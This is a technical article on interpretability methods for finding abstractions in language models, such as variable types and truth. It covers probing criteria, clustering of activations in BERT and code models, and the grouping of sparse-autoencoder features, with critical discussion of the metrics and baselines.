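# Finding Hidden Abstractions in Language Models by Clustering, Probing and Ablation

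## What it means for a model to represent something the text does not show

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, want to know whether those numbers group inputs by properties the text does not state, such as the type of a variable in a program, the position of a simulated robot halfway through its instructions, or the truth of a sentence. Such a property is called an abstraction. The meaning of the input determines it, and it can stay the same when the wording changes. The surface form is the text as written, including its words, names, punctuation and their order.

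Abstractions usually occur with particular surface forms, so it is hard to tell which of the two a model represents. Strings in a program tend to come with quotation marks, and false sentences tend to pair words that seldom occur together. A model could sort its inputs by these cues alone, and an observer might still conclude that it represents type and truth.

### From tokens to points in a space

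A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d often runs to thousands. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for a late token can pick up something from an earlier one. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer k as

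h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where hₖ stands for the vectors after layer k. Both parts only ever add. The vector after any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have written to it since. This running vector is the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so activations can lie close together, form clusters, or fall on either side of a plane. The token `n` enters the first layer with much the same vector wherever it occurs. Over the next few layers, attention mixes in information from the context, so the activations for `n` can end up at quite different points and reflect something the token itself does not show.

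A neuron is a single unit of the network, one number in such a vector. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that nothing guarantees each property its own neuron, like the "gnostic cell" of neuroscience that fires only for one's grandmother. One neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, and a network may spread one concept over many neurons, an arrangement known as distributed representation, which Barez and colleagues trace to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1) and (1, −1) for integers, and (1, 3) and (−1, 1) for strings. Neither neuron separates the types by itself, because each takes the value 1 for an integer and again for a string. But the first activation minus the second is 2 for every integer and −2 for every string, so the type lies along a direction in the space.

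According to the linear representation hypothesis, which generalises this picture, a concept corresponds to a direction, and the projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues count the hypothesis among the field's unproven working assumptions. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), whether it holds depends on the model, layer, property and data set.

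### A variable and a capital city

One Python program begins with `n = 7` and another with `n = "7"`. The first `n` is an integer and the second is a string, which is text. If both programs contain the line `print(n * 2)` ten lines later, the first prints 14 and the second prints 77. If a model tracks types, its activation at that later `n` should differ between the programs in the way that integers generally differ from strings. The quotation marks in the opening line are a good but imperfect cue to the type, since `n = str(7)` makes a string without any and `n = len("7")` makes an integer despite having them.

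Sentences with different wording can also share the same property. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both true, and swapping the countries makes both false. A model that recorded only how often two names occur together would score Paris with France high and Paris with Australia low. Those scores match the truth of the two affirmative sentences but get both negated ones backwards. On a data set without negations, nobody could distinguish these scores from a representation of truth.

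The cases also differ in that the type of n follows from the program text and the rules of Python, while the truth of the sentences depends on where Paris is. A model that has only ever processed text can learn where Paris is only from other text.

### The hypothesis that training on form yields only form

There is a theoretical argument for expecting a model to represent only the cues in the text. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, however much data it gets. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I that pairs each expression e with the communicative intents i that people can use it to evoke. These intents concern something outside language, and a text corpus contains only the expressions.

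Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict one speaker's replies from statistical patterns alone, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other speaker, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

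Bender and Koller's second thought experiment concerns code more directly. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They argue that this request is unfair because the training data lack what the task needs. They concede that public code contains unit tests, short checks that specify what output a function should give for some input, and that a learner equipped by its developer to interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) develops the idea formally, asking what a learner can get from assertions in general. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026),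 assertions are enough to emulate meaning in languages with a strong kind of semantic transparency, but emulation may become uncomputable once an expression, such as the variable n, can take different values in different contexts. This result limits what a learner can do across whole classes of languages, and it does not settle what a particular model does with ordinary Python.

Experimenters usually test a narrower claim. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes it as the hypothesis that models trained purely on form produce text only according to "surface statistical correlations" in the training data. The paper attributes this hypothesis to Bender and Koller, whose position is somewhat different. They accept that a model learns some reflection of meaning and that its internal vectors capture properties such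 as similarity between words. They deny that this amounts to meaning, because the vectors lack an interpretation in the world. A model could therefore contain a direction that tracks the type of every variable without having learned, by their definition, what any program means. Finding that direction would refute the surface-statistics hypothesis but leave much of their thesis intact. The gap between the two claims is smaller for code, because Bender and Koller define the meaning of code as its execution.

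How widely the thesis applies depends on how meaning is defined. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the proof convincing if meaning is a relation between language and a non-linguistic reality, but notes that there are other mainstream definitions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill locate meaning in how a system's internal states relate to one another, which text could partly teach. It also reports that Ellie Pavlick thinks the objections are premature until someone has characterised the models' representations. The argument also covers only systems that learn from form alone, and developers now follow training on text with training on human judgements of the model's answers.

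A recent theorem helps to sort the cases. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how often any decoder could recover a speaker's intended meaning M from any representation of an utterance U, a language model's activations included. For a finite set of K possible meanings, the probability p of success obeys

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(K − 1)

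Here H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the utterance is known, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If an utterance leaves four readings equally likely, the bound is one in four, the same as guessing. More text does not help, because the missing information is in the speaker's situation. Where the text determines the meaning, H(M | U) is zero and the bound imposes no limit. This is true for the type of n and, provided the world stays as it is, for the truth of "Paris is in France", but not for "it is raining here". In the first two cases, the limits of text do not rule out an internal representation, but whether a given model has one is an empirical question.

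### Five tests

Any two inputs produce some difference in activations, so a difference alone does not show that a model tracks an abstraction. That claim requires much more to be true, and each part of it can be false even if the others are true.

1. The property can be decoded. A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, predicts "integer" or "string" correctly for programs outside its training set.
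2. Surface cues do not explain the decoding. The probe is still right about `n = str(7)` and `n = len("7")`, where a detector of quotation marks is wrong.
3. The decoding transfers across surface forms. A probe that researchers fit to affirmative sentences also works on negated ones.
4. The model's own computation uses the property. Ablation, the removal of part of what the model computes, takes the type out of the activations, and the model no longer completes `n * 2` correctly, though it otherwise works as before.
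5. When the internal value is wrong, behaviour goes wrong accordingly. If the activations mark an integer 7 as a string, the model should answer 77, and not just any wrong number.

Successful decoding is compatible with the hypothesis that the model has learned only surface statistics. Activations preserve most of the input, so a sufficiently powerful probe could recover the program's opening line from them and compute the type from that line. Davies and Khakzar give an extreme case in which engineers attach a language model to a frozen image encoder and train it to write captions. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, but this doesn't mean the encoder represents everything in the captions. Controls for surface cues address only the alternative explanations that the experimenter has thought of. Transfer to new wording can expose others, so it should be tested separately.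 *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* distinguishes how a representation is formed from the input from how it is used to produce the output. Decoding, controls and transfer all concern formation, so they cannot establish that the model uses the representation.

### Harding's three criteria

Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a "representation". In the philosophy paper *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) wants the word to help explain why a system succeeds at a task, in the sense that the system would have failed if it had not represented a given property. She splits the model at some layer and position of the residual stream. The layers below produce an activation h, and the layers above turn it into an output. On her account, the pattern of activations across a task represents a property Z if it carries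 information about Z, the system uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

Decoding tests whether an activation h carries information about a property Z. The mutual information I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) is the amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. We cannot measure it directly, but a probe's expected loss is never lower than H(Z | h), so a low enough loss guarantees that the mutual information is high.

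Use is harder to define, because nobody knows how the upper layers read the activation. Harding uses probes as a substitute for those layers. An intervention counts as removing the information about Z if it makes every successful and plausible probe for Z less certain and leaves the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. A probe is plausible if the upper layers could be reading the activation in the same way. If the output gets worse after such an intervention, the system was using Z. The second condition matters because one vector carries many properties at once. Suppose a model must choose between "wave" and "waves" after "the man with the children". An edit that removes information about singular and plural might also disrupt the model's parse of the sentence, and the damaged parse would then make the choice worse.

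Misrepresenting Z is different from not representing it. A model misrepresents Z when its activations carry information about Z in general but give the wrong value in a particular case. In Harding's invented example, BERT, a language model used to judge grammar, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher edits the activation until the probes move towards "noun", while holding other properties steady. The explanation fails unless BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

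Philosophers disagree about whether this last criterion is needed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) recalls that for the philosopher Fred Dretske a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. An account of representation based only on information in this sense leaves no room for error, which is a reason to require something more. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for beliefs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, and also objects that Harding's account loses generality by tying representation to a particular task. Whether or not the definition requires it, a matching error is useful evidence, because clumsy interference can make a model worse in many ways but will seldom make it answer 77.

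This scheme has no separate criterion for the demands about surface cues and transfer. They enter through the choice of probes, since a probe that merely memorises its examples is not a plausible stand-in for the upper layers, and through the requirement to leave other properties unchanged. Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that they are necessary and sufficient, and treats representation as a matter of degree. She also accepts the awkward consequence that, if two properties occur together so consistently in the training data that no intervention can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. For example, if every string a model had ever seen was in quotation marks, and no integer was, there might be no answer to whether the model tracked the type or the marks.

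## Clustering token activations

Clustering may reveal distinctions that nobody had thought to test for, because it doesn't need labeled examples. A probe does, so it can find only properties that a researcher already had in mind. A clustering algorithm sorts a large set of activations into groups whose members lie close together, and researchers then look for what the members of each group have in common. But without labels to guide it, the algorithm groups activations by whatever most affects the distances between them, which can easily be the spelling of the tokens.

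### Clustering BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues clustered the activations of BERT, a model Google trained to fill in missing words. They ran news sentences through BERT and recorded each word's activation at each of the model's 12 layers, averaging the vectors where BERT had split a word into pieces. They then clustered each layer's activations separately using agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with every activation in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until K clusters remain. They set K to 1,000.

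Ward's criterion decides which two clusters to merge. Add up the squared distances between all the activations and the means of their own clusters. This total is zero at the start and grows as clusters merge, and the algorithm always chooses the merger that adds least to it. Merging clusters A and B, which contain |A| and |B| activations and have means μ_A and μ_B, adds

|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

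where the last factor is the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between coordinates.

This rule can miss a property that the activations contain. Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations puts the variable `n` at (0, 0) when it is an integer and at (0, 2) when it is a string, and puts the variable `x` at (10, 0) and (10, 2) in the same two cases. Merging the two activations for `n` adds ½ × 4 = 2 to the total, while merging the two integers adds ½ × 100 = 50. The algorithm therefore joins `n` with `n`, then `x` with `x`, and finally everything. No value of K groups the two integers together without the strings, although the second coordinate gives the type perfectly and a probe would easily find it. So the lack of a cluster for some property is weak evidence that the model does not represent it. Each activation also belongs to exactly one cluster, although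 a token can be a string, a function argument and a misspelt word all at once. Researchers can avoid this limit by first splitting activations into the features of a sparse autoencoder and then grouping those features.

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of activations, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of activations. Clustering 200,000 activations takes about 400 GB. Dalvi and colleagues had 5 million tokens, which they cut to about 210,000 by dropping function words, words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times.

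Three annotators then looked at 279 of the 1,000 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of the clusters (87%) to be meaningful and gave these 174 different labels. One cluster held decimal numbers in percentages, such as the 9.6 in "9.6 percent", and another held decimals in sums of money, such as the 9.6 in "9.6 billion Euros". The two were siblings, meaning the algorithm would have merged them with each other next. Standard part-of-speech tags label both as cardinal numbers, so a probe for those tags would not have revealed the split.

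Dalvi and colleagues also automatically compared the clusters with existing word classes, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens belonged to one class. In the last layer, 297 clusters matched a part of speech and 229 matched a pattern of capitalisation. Shared letter sequences dominated the embedding layer, which holds the vectors that enter the first layer, and became less common in later layers. Parts of speech were most prominent in the middle and upper layers. Matches with groups of words related in meaning, such as family members, were strongest at the embedding layer and declined after the middle layers. So some clusters that look semantic exist before the model has processed any context.

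### Clustering models of code

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to programs in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* and called it Code Concept Analysis. They studied CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on code and accompanying text; UniXcoder, which adds training tasks meant to capture the structure of code; and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a newer model that generates code. The programs came from CodeNet, a large collection of solutions to programming problems.

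Some researchers have replaced hierarchical clustering with K-means. K-means starts from K provisional centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats until nothing changes. It is designed to reduce the same total squared distance as Ward's criterion, but without comparing every pair of activations. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) compared the two methods on versions of BERT trained to tag parts of speech. K-means needed about 14 GB of memory for 906,000 activations, while hierarchical clustering needed 450 GB for 245,000. On equal data, 60% of the K-means clusters matched a part of speech, compared with 48% of the hierarchical ones.

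In experiments on speech, however, *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found that k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, which suits language badly because a few words are very common and most are rare. Token frequencies in code are at least as uneven. Sharma and colleagues discarded every token that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int`, `{` and `;`, because these would have dominated the clusters. They sorted the remaining tokens, about 310,000, into 350 clusters per layer.

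Researchers labelled the clusters in several ways. Simple string matching found clusters whose tokens share a prefix, a suffix or a style of capitalisation. For syntax, they used Tree-sitter, a parser that turns a program into a tree and gives each token a role, such as access modifier (`public`, `private`, `protected`) or comparison operator. There is no comparable tool for labelling what tokens do in a program, so students with experience of Java named 500 clusters by hand, and the researchers later used language models. Without example lines of code, GPT-4o called a cluster of `<` tokens "Opening Bracket", although they constrained a type. When GPT-4o was given a better prompt, an expert preferred its semantic tags to the students' for 83% of the clusters. The comparison tests how well a name fits a list of tokens, and a name can fit well even if the model grouped the tokens for some other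 reason.

### Alignment and coverage

Write Cₑ for the tokens in a discovered cluster and Cₕ for the tokens that carry a given label. Sharma and colleagues use two scores, each of which is either 0 or 1:

α(Cₑ) = 1 if |Cₑ ∩ Cₕ| / |Cₑ| ≥ θ for at least one label

κ(Cₕ) = 1 if |Cₑ ∩ Cₕ| / |Cₑ| ≥ θ for at least one cluster

The fraction is the cluster's purity, the share of its tokens that carry the label, and the researcher picks the threshold θ. Alignment is the average of α over all clusters, and coverage is the average of κ over all labels. If 46 of a cluster's 50 tokens are access modifiers, its purity is 92%, so it counts as aligned at a threshold of 90% but not at 95%.

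Both formulas divide by the size of the cluster, and neither measures how much of the label the cluster contains. Those 46 tokens are enough to cover the label "access modifier" whether the programs contain 60 access modifiers or 60,000, and the rest may be scattered over many other clusters. The scores also favor small clusters. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cluster that contains only "bad" and "worse" and so counts as a perfect match for "adjective". If every activation had its own cluster, alignment would be 100% for any model.

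The table gives the results for the models before any fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. The threshold is 90% for syntactic labels and 80% for spelling. All figures are for the last layer, except the spelling figures for DeepSeek-Coder, which are for layer 12.

| Model | Clusters aligned with a syntactic label | Syntactic labels covered | Clusters with a shared prefix | Clusters with a shared suffix |
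|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 328 of 350 | 50.0% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| UniXcoder | 96 of 350 | 6.9% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 274 of 350 | 27.8% | 26.0% | 20.6% |

CodeBERT's 328 aligned clusters match only 36 of the 72 labels, about nine clusters per label, so they are weaker evidence that the model organises code by syntax than their number suggests. Something other than syntactic role must separate clusters that share a label, and the last columns suggest that it is often spelling. For example, one cluster contains variable names that end in 1, such as `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1`. All of them are identifiers, so the cluster is syntactically pure, but the shared digit is a simpler explanation of why they are together.

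Many syntactic labels also follow from the token alone. In Java, `public` is an access modifier wherever it occurs, and `==` is always a comparison. A table of each token's usual role would score well on such clusters without using context.

Only 96 of UniXcoder's clusters aligned, however, so high alignment is not guaranteed. Sharma and colleagues emphasise that the three models share most of their common semantic labels and follow similar trends across layers, but the models differ greatly in alignment. Clustering cannot show whether UniXcoder represents less syntax or represents it along directions that contribute little to distance, like the type in the two-dimensional example. After fine-tuning on syntactic labels, 343 of UniXcoder's 350 clusters aligned.

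### The Cluster Sensitivity Index

If clusters reflect what code does, they should survive edits that change only how it is written. To test this, Sharma and colleagues edited the programs, clustered the new activations, and compared the two sets of clusters. The Jaccard similarity of two clusters is the number of tokens they share divided by the number that occur in either. An algorithm pairs each old cluster with a new one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the Cluster Sensitivity Index (CSI) is

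CSI = 1 − average Jaccard similarity of the pairs

A CSI of 0 means no tokens changed clusters. If every cluster had 12 tokens, lost two and gained two others, each pair of clusters would share 10 of 14 distinct tokens, and the CSI would be 0.286.

That is almost exactly the average that Sharma and colleagues report, 0.288, which they take as a sign that the clusters are stable and grounded in meaning. Their average covers 14 comparisons. Eleven are edits to code, which average 0.312 on their own. The other three involve fine-tuned versions of the model, and two of these have a CSI of exactly 0. Those zeros are hard to reconcile with their finding that fine-tuning CodeBERT to recognise programming languages cut the share of clusters with a common prefix from 32.9% to 12.3%.

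The CSI was 0.325 for renaming identifiers, 0.416 for inserting statements that do nothing, and 0.469 for shuffling the order of statements. Clusters based purely on spelling would have changed when identifiers were renamed but not when statements were shuffled. Shuffling changed the clusters more than renaming did, so context clearly affects them. But clusters based purely on meaning would not have changed after either edit, provided that the shuffled statements did not depend on one another.

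It is also unclear how much of the movement the edits caused. K-means can produce different clusters from different starting centres, even on the same input, so Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran it from three random starts in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. Sharma and colleagues' table of edits doesn't include the CSI between two runs on unedited code, which would be the natural baseline. If two such runs differed by 0.3, most of the edits would have had little effect of their own.

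### From a named cluster to a tracked abstraction

Even when a cluster is pure, stable and easy to name, the conclusion that the model tracks the named property depends on several choices by the researcher as well as on the activations.

The researcher has to choose K, the number of clusters. Standard methods look for the point where extra clusters stop reducing the total distance by much (the elbow method), or measure how much closer activations are to their own cluster than to the next (the silhouette method). When Durrani and colleagues tried both on BERT, the elbow method produced many tiny clusters and the silhouette method selected just 10. They settled on 600 by trial and error and found the same broad trends with 1,000. This suggests the trends don't depend on the exact number, but it doesn't show that either set of clusters is the model's own. In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir, Kabra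 and Reddy (2024) instead linked each token's input vector to its nearest neighbours and looked for densely connected groups. For the model ALBERT, linking each token to 100 neighbours produced 8 groups, and linking it to 6 produced 8,626. The coarse groups included names of people and places, while the fine ones followed the forms of words more closely. The same vectors can therefore seem to be organised by abstractions or by surface form, depending on the setting.

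Discarding frequent tokens also affects the results. When Hawasly and colleagues removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, the share of parts of speech that clusters in Meta's Llama-2 could cover fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. Sharma and colleagues' filter removes `int`, one of the clearest type markers in Java, so their clusters are a poor guide to how CodeBERT treats integer declarations.

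The cluster names are also open to question. Dalvi and colleagues count any linguistic relation as a concept, including a shared prefix, so a cluster can be meaningful in many ways. They told annotators to consider semantics first and syntax second, which may partly explain why 152 of the 174 labels are semantic, while the automatic comparison mostly found parts of speech and capital letters. One cluster contains "Moms", "Granny", "Aunt", "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper". Dalvi and colleagues describe it as feminine roles and regard it as a sign of bias, but "family and household" fits just as well. Researchers could test the two names by checking whether a male nurse or a grandfather would fall in the cluster. They could also hide random groups of words among the clusters and count how many of these groups annotators also find meaningful, much as probing studies use random labels.

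Even when a cluster's name fits, its tokens may be grouped only because they occur in similar contexts. Sharma and colleagues found a cluster that contains `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, and interpret it as mathematical operations. These functions compute similar things, but they also occur in similar places, often after `Math.` and next to numbers. A system that only counted which tokens occur near which others would probably group them too, without representing anything about absolute values or powers.

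### Baselines that would separate the explanations

Static embeddings can test this suspicion. Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate transformers, give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that appear near it across a corpus. The vector for `max` is the same in every program, so a cluster of static embeddings cannot depend on what a particular program does. If static embeddings trained on the same code also group `abs` with `max`, the cluster in CodeBERT is not evidence of anything beyond co-occurrence.

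Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for everyday English in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from classic psychology experiments and ran K-means on vectors from more than 40 language models. They scored agreement with the human categories from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. The models' input embeddings, which contain no context, averaged about 0.45, and the best layers reached about 0.55. Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as many current models at their best. Most of the agreement can therefore be reached without processing context, and the same may well be true of functions in a programming library. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) uses an even simpler baseline, which gives each dictionary word its own cluster, to measure how much of a grouping follows from word identity.

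An untrained model can show which clusters arise without learning. It has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights, so it has learned nothing about which tokens occur together. It still receives the tokens and their positions, so words that share a piece also share part of their input. `tab1`, `sum1` and `ans1` could therefore form a cluster, whereas `abs` and `max` should not. A cluster that appears only after training reflects something learned, though this may be no more than co-occurrence.

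Some clusters would pass both comparisons. Sharma and colleagues found that `<` can fall into one cluster when it compares two numbers and another when it opens a block of PHP code, and BERT separates 9.6 in a percentage from 9.6 in a sum of money. No static embedding can make these distinctions. However, the next character is enough to identify the PHP marker, which is `<?`, and a neighbouring word such as "percent" or "billion" is enough to identify the type of number. These cases need one more baseline, which clusters each token's static embedding together with those of its neighbours.

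The variable `n` from the earlier example would be a harder case. In the line `print(n * 2)`, neither the token nor its neighbours show whether `n` is an integer or a string. Suppose the activations for that `n` fell into two clusters by type, and an `n` defined by `n = str(7)` fell in the string cluster despite the lack of quotation marks. Spelling, static embeddings and adjacent tokens could not explain that result. The example clusters from Sharma and colleagues instead consist of tokens with similar spellings or similar roles.

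Clustering alone also doesn't show whether the model uses a grouping. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) manipulated activations according to the most relevant cluster and changed up to 46% of the predictions. Yu, Garg and colleagues removed the direction of the assigned cluster from the activation that determines the answer. With K-means clusters and a task of sorting news by topic, this changed RoBERTa's confidence by 0.718 and Llama-2's by only 0.010. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had been fine-tuned for the task, while Llama-2 had not. Fine-tuning pulls the last layers towards the output classes, so removing a cluster's direction from RoBERTa may also remove the answer.

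Durrani and colleagues changed the input to a hate-speech detector based on ALBERT to test whether it used the clusters found in its activations. They looked for clusters made up of words from sentences labelled toxic and put those words, one at a time, in front of sentences the detector had classified as harmless. With words from the five most effective clusters in the last layer, the classification flipped 91.5% of the time. The clusters were clearly related to the output, but they captured the detector's reliance on individual words.

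## Grouping neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Grouping token activations puts each token in only one group. Grouping the model's units instead avoids this limit, because many units respond to each token and they can belong to different groups. Neurons are the obvious units to start with, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

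Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it encodes several unrelated properties. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that encodes both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so some neurons have to encode more than one.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three properties of a text: that it is Python code, a recipe or a poem. It can give these the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron then responds to all three. A later layer can still recover each property by taking the dot product of the activation with that property's direction and treating negative results as zero. If the text is only Python, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the later layer gets 1, 0 and 0, which is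 correct. If the text is a recipe written in Python, the activation is the sum (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer gets 0.5 for both properties instead of 1. Sharing neurons therefore works well only if the properties are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

In two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues found neurons that were each linked to more than 500 features. Grouping such neurons would mix together everything they respond to.

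### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes an activation x of n numbers and rewrites it as a list a of d feature activations. The number d is usually much larger than n, but almost all the entries of a are zero for any one input. The SAE then rebuilds x from a. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the steps as

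z = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc

a = Act(z)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

where training sets the matrices W and the constant vectors b. The first two lines are the encoder. Each feature has its own row of W_enc, and the dot product of that row with the centred activation gives the feature a score. In the basic version, the function Act (called ReLU) replaces negative scores with zero. A feature fires on a token when its activation is above zero. The third line is the decoder. Each feature has a column of W_dec, its decoder vector, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these vectors in proportion to the feature activations.

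Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the feature activations and multiplies the total by a constant λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could use every feature for every input. The Top-K version keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero instead of using a penalty.

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no term for meaning. After training, a person or a language model labels each feature by reading the passages where it fires most strongly and describing what they have in common. SAE features tend to fire in more consistent contexts than neurons do, so they are easier to label. But what those contexts have in common can be a spelling or a punctuation mark as easily as a type.

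Geometry also gives a reason to look at groups of features. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. If other examples surround the concept, no single feature can isolate it, but several features that must all fire can enclose it from different sides. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works whenever no other example lies inside the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples.

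### Three measures of similarity

The simplest way to group features is by the angle between their decoder vectors. The cosine of the angle is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two features with a high cosine write to the residual stream in similar directions, but they can have different meanings. Gong and colleagues found many pairs of features with overlapping directions and unrelated descriptions, as expected under superposition.

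Angles can also reflect a word's surface form. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for relations that appear as a constant difference between vectors, so that Vienna minus Austria would point the same way as Bern minus Switzerland. A first search among SAE features found mostly noise. In the early activations of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the main direction of variation was word length, which interfered with the comparison because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. The expected pattern became far clearer after applying linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions along which labelled groups differ most compared with the spread inside each group. Because this method needs the groups in advance, it can only clarify relations that are already known.

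Another way is to group features by their descriptions. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each feature, turned the descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model, and merged features whose descriptions were similar enough. They wanted the features to be equally detailed, since an SAE may split one neuron into features for several breeds of dog and another into features for cats and cars. They used four similarity thresholds, from 0.40 down to 0.15, because no single one is obviously right. Since this method compares only the descriptions, any mistakes in them carry over to the groups. Two features described as "variable names" would be grouped together even if one responded to integers and the other to strings.

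The remaining way is to group features that fire together. This needs neither labels nor directions, only a record of which features fire in which stretches of text. If feature i fires in nᵢ of N blocks of text, and feature j in nⱼ, their phi coefficient is

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(nᵢ(N − nᵢ) nⱼ(N − nⱼ))

where m₁₁ counts the blocks in which both fire, m₀₀ those in which neither does, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ those in which only one does. Suppose that, over 1,000 blocks, two features fire in 100 each and together in 60. Then 40 blocks contain only the first, 40 only the second, and 860 neither, so

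φ = (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / 90,000 = 0.56

Independent features with these frequencies would coincide in about 10 blocks and have a phi of 0.

Phi corrects for how common the features are, unlike simpler measures such as Jaccard similarity. Two independent features that each fire in 900 of the 1,000 blocks will both fire in about 810 of them. Their phi is 0, but the Jaccard similarity of their two sets of blocks is 810/990 = 0.82, compared with only 60/140 = 0.43 for the related pair above. Grouping by Jaccard similarity would therefore tend to put common features together whether or not they were related.

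### Groups that fire together and point together

Li and colleagues applied this to an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut each into at most four blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features fired in each block, counting only activations above 1. They then grouped the features by spectral clustering, without using the features' directions. This method treats the features as a network, with phi as the strength of each link, and cuts the network where the links are weak.

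With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for chat messages and parliamentary debates and one for scientific papers. To name the groups, Li and colleagues ran another 10,000 documents through the model and checked which group had the largest share of its features firing in each type of document.

They then asked whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict a feature's group from its decoder vector alone, and tested it on a held-out 20% of features. The real decoder vectors did better than random directions by 74 standard deviations. They also grouped the features by angle and measured how well this grouping agreed with the one based on co-firing. The agreement exceeded that for shuffled labels by 954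 standard deviations. Of the five measures of co-firing they tried, phi matched the geometry best.

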